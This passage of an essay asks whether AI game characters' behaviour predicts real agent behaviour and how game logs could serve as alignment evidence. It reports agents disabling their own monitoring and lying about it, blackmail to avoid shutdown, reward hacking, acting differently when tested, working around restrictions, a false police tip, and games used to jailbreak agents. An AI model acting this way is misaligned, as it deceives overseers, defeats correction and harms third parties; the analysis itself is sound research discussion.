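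In *On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour*, Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues (2020) compared the behavior of EVE Online players from 106 countries with two international indexes of violence. Players from more violent countries destroyed more computer-controlled ships but were less aggressive toward other players, so treating attacks on players as a sign of a violent environment would get the direction wrong. These are national averages and can't show whether a person who is aggressive in the game is also aggressive outside it.

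Players' circumstances also affected how they traded in EVE. Players from countries with high unemployment traded more cautiously. This supports Lehdonvirta's argument that the term "virtual world" leads to false assumptions about these games, such as that they are separate from the rest of life.

A result from one game may not even hold in another. Müller and colleagues describe a model of group formation that fit both street gangs and guilds in World of Warcraft. When other researchers applied an adapted version to EverQuest II, which had different rules and rewards, it failed. Findings from Fortnite may likewise not apply to Where Winds Meet, and findings from either game are even less likely to apply to an office.

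### A model playing a villain

The objection that games lack real stakes applies differently to models than to people. Human players know that a plague in a game can't kill them, but a model has no body to protect in a game or in an office. In both settings, it has a prompt and perhaps some tools, so the question is how much its behavior changes when the prompt describes an inn instead of a help desk.

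Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is always playing a part. A language model produces a likely continuation of a text, so if the text begins by describing a character, the model writes what that character would probably say. The conversation adds to the description and can override it, which is how users get a chatbot to play a role its designers never intended.

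A person playing Twenty Questions picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object without naming it doesn't pick one, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. A suspect in a mystery game could work the same way. If his prompt mentions a guilty secret but doesn't specify it, there is no fixed secret for the player to discover, and he may confess to theft in one run and murder in the next.

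On this account, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" and has no real character for a jailbreak to expose. A model that voices a poisoner has shown that it can write a poisoner's lines, and it will write a nurse's lines if prompted differently. Vader's contempt for Spanish speakers is therefore little evidence of how Gemini would treat a customer who writes in Spanish.

But the helpful assistant is also a role, and something in an agent's work can cue a different one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that training data contain many stories about rogue AI, and a model may continue such a story if its situation resembles one. They also acknowledge that when role-play has real effects, for instance through email, the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that plays at it "starts to look a little moot". On this account, an agent should behave outside a game much as it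 does inside one wherever the cues are similar. If the hotel chain tells its agent that only the bank balance counts, as Andon Labs tells its vending agents, the agent may be just as ruthless.

Role-play can't be the whole explanation either. Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, which companies have not yet trained to be assistants. That training gives models default behavior, which differs from one model to another. In Emergence AI's towns, Claude agents committed no crimes, while Gemini agents with the same roles committed hundreds. Something other than the role caused that difference, and it could also affect how the models behave outside the game.

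### Evidence that deception carries over

If models represent deception internally in the same way in a game and elsewhere, a detector trained in one setting should work in the other. In their 2025 study of Among Us, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested such detectors, called probes. Probes trained on prompts that told a model to pretend to be dishonest also worked in the game, with an AUC above 0.95. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive statement higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

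That result shows transfer from outside the game into it, but predicting office behavior from a game requires transfer in the other direction. *Telling FIBS* reports probes that detect sabotage, but only one family of its data comes from Among Us, so the result doesn't show what a probe could learn from that game alone.

There may also be no single signal of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes across several kinds of deception. Choosing the best single probe for all of them raised the AUC by 0.032, and matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results. On artificial data, however, probes chosen in advance for a known kind of deception often beat the baseline. Detecting an impostor who dodges a question about a body may therefore require a different probe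 from detecting an accounting agent that invents a receipt.

Training can spread behavior further than a prompt can. When Marta lies to a player, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, and the next conversation starts without the lie. If a studio trained the model on thousands of her conversations, the changed weights would affect everything the model did afterward.

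In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of gaming the rules in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a flawed grading method instead of writing a good one. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to evade shutdown, although its training examples contained nothing similar.

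A studio that trains a model on games won by trickery has good reason to test it in ordinary conversation before using it for anything else. Lines that belong to a clearly labeled villain may affect the model's behavior outside the game less than the examples in *School of Reward Hacks*, which showed an assistant cheating at its own job, because the model can learn the villain's lines as facts about villains.

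### Recognizing a test and recognizing a story

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent at work.

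A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4 manage a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, they first asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Because they grouped the runs by the model's own conclusion, the gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behavior. Some other factor may have made the model more likely both to blackmail the executive and to call the situation real.

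A game is even easier for a model to recognize than a test, because it has characters such as tenth-century guards and talking vampires. A model that recognizes a story may behave worse because theft and lies are acceptable in stories, whereas a model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be judged. If so, games would overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use, and tests would understate it.

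The danger is greatest when a model treats something real as fiction. A 2026 study found that presenting a task as a game led browsing agents to drop safeguards even though their actions had real effects. The Gray Swan players used a similar method, telling agents they were in a simulation. But knowing that a model recognizes a simulation isn't enough to predict its behavior. Fable 5 condemned price fixing in a simulated market but also considered doing it.

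An experimenter could measure the effect by giving a model the same decision in different settings. For example, Marta and a hotel's booking agent could have the same discount cap, the same tools and the same insistent guest. The comparison would need several models, because failure rates in a game can be inaccurate and still show which model fails most. Suppose three models break the cap in 40, 20 and 10 percent of game conversations, and in 4, 2 and 1 percent of hotel conversations. The game rates are ten times too high but rank the models correctly, which is enough for choosing between them. If the hotel rates were 1, 2 and 4 percent instead, a hotel chain relying on the game results would choose the worst model. Belaza and colleagues made this kind of comparison for people, but no one seems to have made it for game characters.

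### Failures disclosed from real agents

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures by agents that had real tools. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

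Some of this behavior has parallels in games. Claude agents in Emergence AI's town also made false statements about themselves, telling neighbors that they had no credits left. Agents in the town also read too much into the description of an arson tool, although that description invited misbehavior in a way that a routine instruction does not. Fable 5 looked for a way around a rule when it considered proposing a price agreement under another name.

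The reports from released games describe nothing like an agent weakening its own monitoring or acting on an outside website, and most characters have no means of doing either. When the engine blocks Marta's discount, she can't edit the rule or find another till, so her record would be clean even if the model would have tried to do so given the means. Agents in research simulations have more freedom, but they can still use only the tools their designers supply.

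Most failures in released games begin with a player who is trying to cause one, but in OpenAI's two cases, routine instructions led to the failures. Games are therefore more informative about agents that deal with people trying to manipulate them than about agents that meet an obstacle while working alone.

### Different models behind the characters

Even when a game closely matches a situation outside it, the models involved may be very different. Game characters have to answer quickly and cheaply, so studios often choose small models, such as the 2-billion-parameter model behind PUBG Ally. Companies can afford larger models for difficult agent work, but the models in the disclosed failures were not all large. They included Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's current model lines.

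Some failures become rarer in better models. A larger model got every total right in the merchant experiment, and newer trading agents hardly drifted under pressure that had misled older ones. Pricing behavior changed less. Fish and colleagues' main results held for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A small model may seem more honest than a large one only because it can't keep a lie consistent. The hotel chain would learn more by running Marta's inn on the model it plans to use than by studying logs from a cheaper one.

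Whether a finding transfers depends mainly on whether its cause is also present outside the game.

| Finding in a game or simulation | What it might predict | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players settle on one marketplace | Where traders outside games gather | Plausible | Traders have the same incentive to meet |
| A character rewards a deed that nobody checked | A refund agent accepting a false claim of a return | Plausible | Both systems rely on a claim instead of a record |
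| A false note misleads an agent for hours | Errors in other agents with long-term memory | Plausible | The agents store and reuse notes in similar ways |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | Agents that set real prices | Plausible if they have similar goals and information | The incentive is the same, but real markets have more sellers and changing demand |
| Players spread or flee a virtual plague | Behavior in a real epidemic | Doubtful | Players come back to life |
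| A character lies without instructions to do so | An office agent's honesty | Doubtful | The model may treat a story as permission |
| A probe detects lies in Among Us | Detection of lies in other work | Doubtful | Different kinds of deception may need different probes |
| A villain tells a lie that the role requires | The same model's honesty as an assistant | None | The role explains the lie |
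| A small model adds up a bill wrongly | A larger model's arithmetic | None | The larger model may not have the weakness |
| No character weakens its own monitoring | Whether an agent with access to monitoring would | None | The characters had no means of trying |

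## Whether game records could serve as evidence about alignment

Outsiders can learn from a failure in a game only if a record shows what caused it. Game companies already collect telemetry, automatic records of what players and characters do, for purposes such as balancing weapons and catching cheats. To get evidence about alignment, which means whether a system does what the people responsible for it intend, a researcher also has to know what the designers intended, what text the model received and what it tried to do.

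### What to record each turn

A video of Marta offering a room at half price shows only an innkeeper giving a discount. These items would let an analyst work out what, if anything, went wrong.

| Item | In Marta's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact name and settings, and the dated persona | Whether an update changed her behavior |
| Full input | The whole prompt as the model received it, with any notes from memory | Whether she had orders to lie, or a false note misled her |
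| Full output | Her spoken line, the discount she proposed and any written reasoning | Whether she tried something the engine refused |
| Tool calls and results | A price lookup and the number it returned | Whether she had the right facts and misreported them |
| Game state before and after | Cellar quest complete, room two at 20 silver | Whether her claims were true and the discount took effect |
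| Player code | A code in place of the player's name | Whether one person caused a hundred failures |

In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) similarly recommends that developers of agents in general log the prompts, tool calls, tool outputs and outcomes of whole runs. Xu argues that without complete records, the random variation in agents' behavior makes their failures hard to debug.

A studio has to save the model's input when the character speaks, because it may not be able to rebuild it later. Epic Games lets island creators change a character's prompt while a game is running, for example to add a player's statistics. The persona on file can then differ from the one the model was using at that moment.

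The output should include proposals that the engine blocked, because a log of applied changes alone would make Marta look honest however often she tried to offer half price. Blocked proposals are arguably the most useful part for safety research, since they show what the model would have done if the engine had been weaker. The analyst also needs the design rules, such as the 25 percent cap, to judge the proposals against.

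Software can create the player code by combining the account number with a secret key. The same player then always gets the same code, and nobody without the key can work back to the account. This doesn't hide what players type, so if a player tells Marta their real name, the name will be in the record.

Storage is a smaller problem. If each prompt and reply took up 16 kilobytes, a game with 50 million exchanges a day would produce 800 gigabytes daily. A studio could reduce this by storing each persona once and referring to it by version number, or by keeping a random 1 percent of exchanges in full. The sample has to be random because keeping only conversations that looked interesting would bias the record in the same way as relying on players' clips.

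### Forty thousand matches without a failure

Suppose Krafton had seen no case of a certain failure, such as Ella deliberately leading her teammate into an ambush, in the roughly 40,000 test matches of PUBG Ally. (Krafton has made no such claim.) The failure could still happen at a low rate. If each match carries the same independent chance p, the chance of seeing none in 40,000 matches is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 40,000 times. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

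(1 − p)^40,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 40,000

This is about one match in 13,000. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The matches were not independent, though, because about 1,000 people played them, up to 40 each on average. Imagine that the failure depends entirely on the player, so that someone who gives orders in a certain way always sets it off and everyone else never does. A player's 40 matches then repeat a single test. There have been only 1,000 tests, and the bound is

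3 / 1,000

or one player in 333. In a game with a million players, as many as 3,000 could have the habit that causes the failure.

Real failures probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of matches, m is the number per player, and ρ measures how similar one player's matches are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 40,000 matches carry as much information as about 8,200 independent ones, and the bound is one match in 2,700. A studio could estimate ρ from more common errors if its records include a code for each player.

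Krafton also kept replacing Ally during the tests. If ten versions shared the matches equally, the last one played 4,000, and its bound would be 3/4,000 even if every match were independent. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If the checks caught only half of them, each bound would double.

### One bad reply in a million

A released game produces far more conversations than anyone can read. Suppose 5 million people play each day and each has one conversation of ten exchanges with a character. That makes 50 million exchanges. If one in a million contains a real failure, there are 50 failures a day. A detector that catches 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else, gives

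real failures flagged: 50 × 0.9 = 45

false alarms: 49,999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 50,000

About one flag in 1,100 is real, so a team that checked 1,000 flags a day would find roughly one failure.

The studio can't correct for this by subtracting the false alarms it expects, because nobody measures a detector's error rate precisely enough. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.101 percent instead of 0.1 percent, there would be 500 more false alarms, eleven times the number of real failures flagged.

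A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it also keeps 90 percent of the real failures and only 0.1 percent of the false alarms, about 40 real failures and 50 false alarms remain, which a person could sort in a morning. A second language model reading the same conversation would tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The game state is a better second check for many failures, as the ledger was in Emergence AI's town. An inventory record could show almost without error whether a reward was unearned, though it wouldn't help detect slurs.

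Game companies have years of experience with the related task of finding players who abuse each other in chat. Researchers at Ubisoft, a French game company, reported in 2023 that their detector ToxBuster flagged 82.1 percent of players whom others had reported for their chat, and that 90 percent of its flags were correct. A detector with one wrong flag in ten is far more precise than one that raises 1,100 flags for each real failure. Much of the difference comes from how common the behavior is, since many players reported for abuse really have been abusive. In 2022 Ubisoft and Riot Games, the developer of League of Legends, announced a project to pool anonymized chat logs for training such detectors.

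Abuse also leads to complaints, which give the researchers examples to learn from, but a player who receives a gift for an imaginary cat has no reason to complain.

### What AI companies have done with chat records

Conversations with ordinary chatbots are the closest existing parallel to game records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without employees reading the conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups that come from too few accounts. Another model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the categories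 with 94 percent accuracy, against 5 percent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

A studio could use this method to find tricks that players have passed around. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern that no single conversation revealed. If many players handed over imaginary objects, their conversations would probably form a visible group too. But the method discards small groups to protect privacy, which removes the rare cases that a safety researcher might want. If only three players get a character to give away the plot, their conversations won't appear in the results. The published results also exclude all customers who reach Claude through its API, as a game normally would.

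Later studies looked for specific harms. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations to find signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, still far more often than the one-in-a-million failure above. Privacy rules kept the researchers from following a person from one conversation to the next. A game researcher with the same limit would miss a character whose persona fades over weeks, and couldn't tell whether a few players caused most of the failures.

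In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe signs of the problem received more approval than usual. A studio that scores its characters by what players like, as Krafton did with Ella, could therefore end up rewarding some misbehavior.

OpenAI has used old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off real conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

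Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between their test setup and the live product. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were usually more accurate than that assumption when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

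The study also set a floor for detecting new kinds of misbehavior at about 0.003 percent of conversations, the same figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a case. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

These records have a clear advantage over ordinary tests because a model should be less likely to suspect that it is being tested. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Players' conversations with characters should resemble real conversations in this respect, although the model may still recognize that it is in a story.

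### Separating a new model from new players

When failures become more common after an update, it is often unclear whether the model or the players changed. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of harm in the rated conversations increased between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the increase to the models, because the mix of people sending in ratings may have changed and users may have come to trust AI more. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehavior by OpenAI's models varied more during the life of one model than between consecutive models, though the company also changed its instructions during that time. A studio that compares the week before an update with the week after could mistake such variation for the effect of the new model.

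Staggering the update helps. Suppose a studio gives its characters a new model on the European servers on May 1 and on the American servers two weeks later. These are invented failure rates per 100,000 conversations:

| Servers | Two weeks before May 1 | Two weeks from May 1 |
|---|---|---|
| European (new model from May 1) | 20 | 30 |
| American (old model throughout) | 20 | 26 |

The European rate rose by 10. The American rate rose by 6 with no change of model, perhaps because a trick had spread on a forum. The estimated effect of the model is the difference between the two:

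(30 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 4 failures per 100,000 conversations

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes both regions would have changed by the same amount without the update, and a school holiday in only one region could make that false. The studio can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months, and whether the American rate also rises by about 4 once those servers get the new model.

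Random assignment is better if the studio can manage it. The software randomly gives each player either the old or the new model, as Gandalf did with its three models, so both groups go through the same holidays and read the same forums. It should assign players instead of single conversations, so that everything Marta remembers about a player comes from one model. The studio would need about 2.2 million conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 24 failures per 100,000, and more if failures cluster by player. The game in the example above would have that many in a day, but a small studio might never reach that number.

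Even then, results from the first weeks can overstate the new model's lasting advantage. Players have had months to develop tricks against the old model, and some of these won't work on the new one. The comparison is accurate for those weeks, but the gap may shrink as players practice.

A studio could also replay old conversations as OpenAI did, which keeps the players' side fixed. This may work better in games than in offices. An office agent depends on files, websites and other services outside the conversation, and a researcher can rarely restore them all to an earlier moment. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the missing tools for coding agents. When it had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and similar resources, another model could hardly tell its imitations from real runs. A game's software already holds most of its world and can often save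 and reload it. The studio could return to the moment when a player asked Marta for half price and have the new model answer several times, since a single reply might be luck.

Replaying a recorded game is reliable only for the character's next reply. A real player would have responded differently to the new Marta, so the rest of the old conversation no longer fits. This limit matters more for studying persona drift, which builds up over many turns, than for studying a character that gives in at once.

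### Conversations that never reach a researcher

Krafton would have to ask players to send in their conversations with Ella, since she runs on their computers. Players who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone trying to get Ella to say something vile has a good reason to refuse. Players can also change the files on their computers, so a record may come from a version of Ella that Krafton never released.

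Records of voice conversations may lack the player's words. When Epic Games introduced its character tool in April 2026, it stated that it "does not store player audio". At that time, Gemini processed the sound directly and wrote the character's reply. Unless another part of the system also made a transcript, a record would contain only the character's side. Someone who read Vader's remark about carcinogens without the question before it could not tell whether a player had tricked him. Epic's statement leaves open whether it keeps written transcripts. The policy sensibly protects players, many of whom are children, and better evidence about characters may not justify weakening it.

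Removing names and publishing only summaries does not fully protect players' privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted specially written conversations in their own copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the invented patient chats they targeted. An attacker who knew a few facts about a player could try something similar in a game.

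Studios also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A full record of a mystery game contains the solution, and prompts can take months to develop. Tamkin and colleagues name competition as one reason AI companies publish little about how people use their models, since rivals could learn about a company's customers from the data.

The law firm Fenwick warns studios in *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026) that "the model said it" is generally no defense for what a character says. It recommends logging as one of several ways to control the legal risk, and suggests that studios able to explain their controls may get through a storefront's review more smoothly. These are good reasons to keep records, but a well-kept log of failures could also help someone suing the studio, which is a reason to show it to as few people as possible.

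### What platforms and laws require

Steam, the largest store mentioned so far, asks developers about safeguards but not results. Valve's *Content Survey* requires developers whose games generate content during play to describe the guardrails that keep that content legal. It also bars adults-only sexual content generated during play. Valve later reworded its questions about AI, but PC Gamer reported that the one about guardrails remained. Players can report games they believe break the law, but this doesn't cover legal misbehavior, such as an innkeeper character giving away rooms. None of these rules requires developers to keep logs or count failures.

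The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on companion chatbots, comes closer to requiring records, but it has an exception for games. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information.

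The law excludes a game's bot only if it is "limited to replies related to the video game" and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. *SB 1119* (2026), the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, lists video game characters among the exclusions without giving these conditions. Ella, who refuses to talk about anything outside the match, probably fits the exception. Zhao Dali, the despondent guard in Where Winds Meet, is a harder case, because players try to raise his self-esteem and can get him to talk about cooking. Failing to fit the exception wouldn't by itself make him a companion chatbot, because he would also have to meet the main definition, but a game that builds friendships over weeks might meet that definition.

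If players can talk a character into a sexual scene, a lawyer could argue that the character is not one that "cannot" discuss such things. The studio's own logs would be the best evidence.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the later bill on September 10, 2026, along with other measures to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The final text (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*) keeps the old definition of a companion chatbot and so keeps the exception for games. Starting in July 2027, operators of covered chatbots that admit children must give outsiders a way to report incidents. They must also keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. They may use a child's personal information to protect users' safety but not for most other purposes, so the law would more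 easily allow a company to do its own monitoring than to transfer the data to a university.

The law also requires independent audits of child safety, with the first due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Operators must post a summary, but any full report that the state's attorney general obtains stays confidential. A June draft would have set up a process for qualified researchers to study anonymized, aggregated audit data, according to the committee's analysis, but the final text leaves it out.

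The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious. It also requires reports of serious incidents, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Serious incidents include deaths, grave harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. If a game character contributed to such harm, the company behind the model might have to report it. A character that gives away treasure or forgets its persona does far too little harm to qualify, so these reports will contain almost none of the failures that players have found.

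### Claims that the records could support

A studio with good records could already say how often one version of Marta tried to exceed her discount cap, how many players were involved, and whether the next version did better. These results would describe one model with one prompt in one game, and would bear on other systems only where the failure is likely to have the same cause. The studio could also use the records to set an upper limit on how often a failure happens, if it knows how many failures its checks miss.

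Game records are weaker evidence of why a model did something than of what it did. A log can show that a character's statement was false without showing whether the character was confused or deceiving the player. Written reasoning helps, but characters that have to answer within a second or two may not produce any.

Without access to the studio's records, outsiders have to trust its definition of a failure, its detector and its choice of what to count. With access, an independent researcher could grade a random sample of conversations again and compare the result with the published failure rate. The release of logs from Emergence AI's town let outsiders run this kind of check on the reported deaths.

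A studio could give researchers access to its game records without handing over everything. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic presented a pilot in August 2026 in which outside researchers ran studies on Claude usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published the resulting summaries. Testers hired to attack the system could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test did not cover attackers who know a study's design and plant conversations in advance. A studio could reduce that risk by letting researchers submit questions and returning only counts.

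Players could also volunteer their conversations. WildChat is a public collection of anonymized transcripts from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. When Williams and colleagues based their predictions on WildChat instead of OpenAI's private records, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A studio could offer a free chapter of a mystery game on the same terms. Players who volunteer may behave better or worse than others, but outsiders could test new models on those conversations without asking the studio.

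Outside access to game records would be most valuable if it covered several studios. Each studio sees only its own prompts and players, so when a character accepts a player's bracketed claim to have done something, the studio can't easily tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault. If characters running on one model accepted such claims in five different games, and characters in the same games running on another model refused them, the model would be the likelier cause. The model's developer could then fix the problem for everyone who uses the model, including people who have never made a game.
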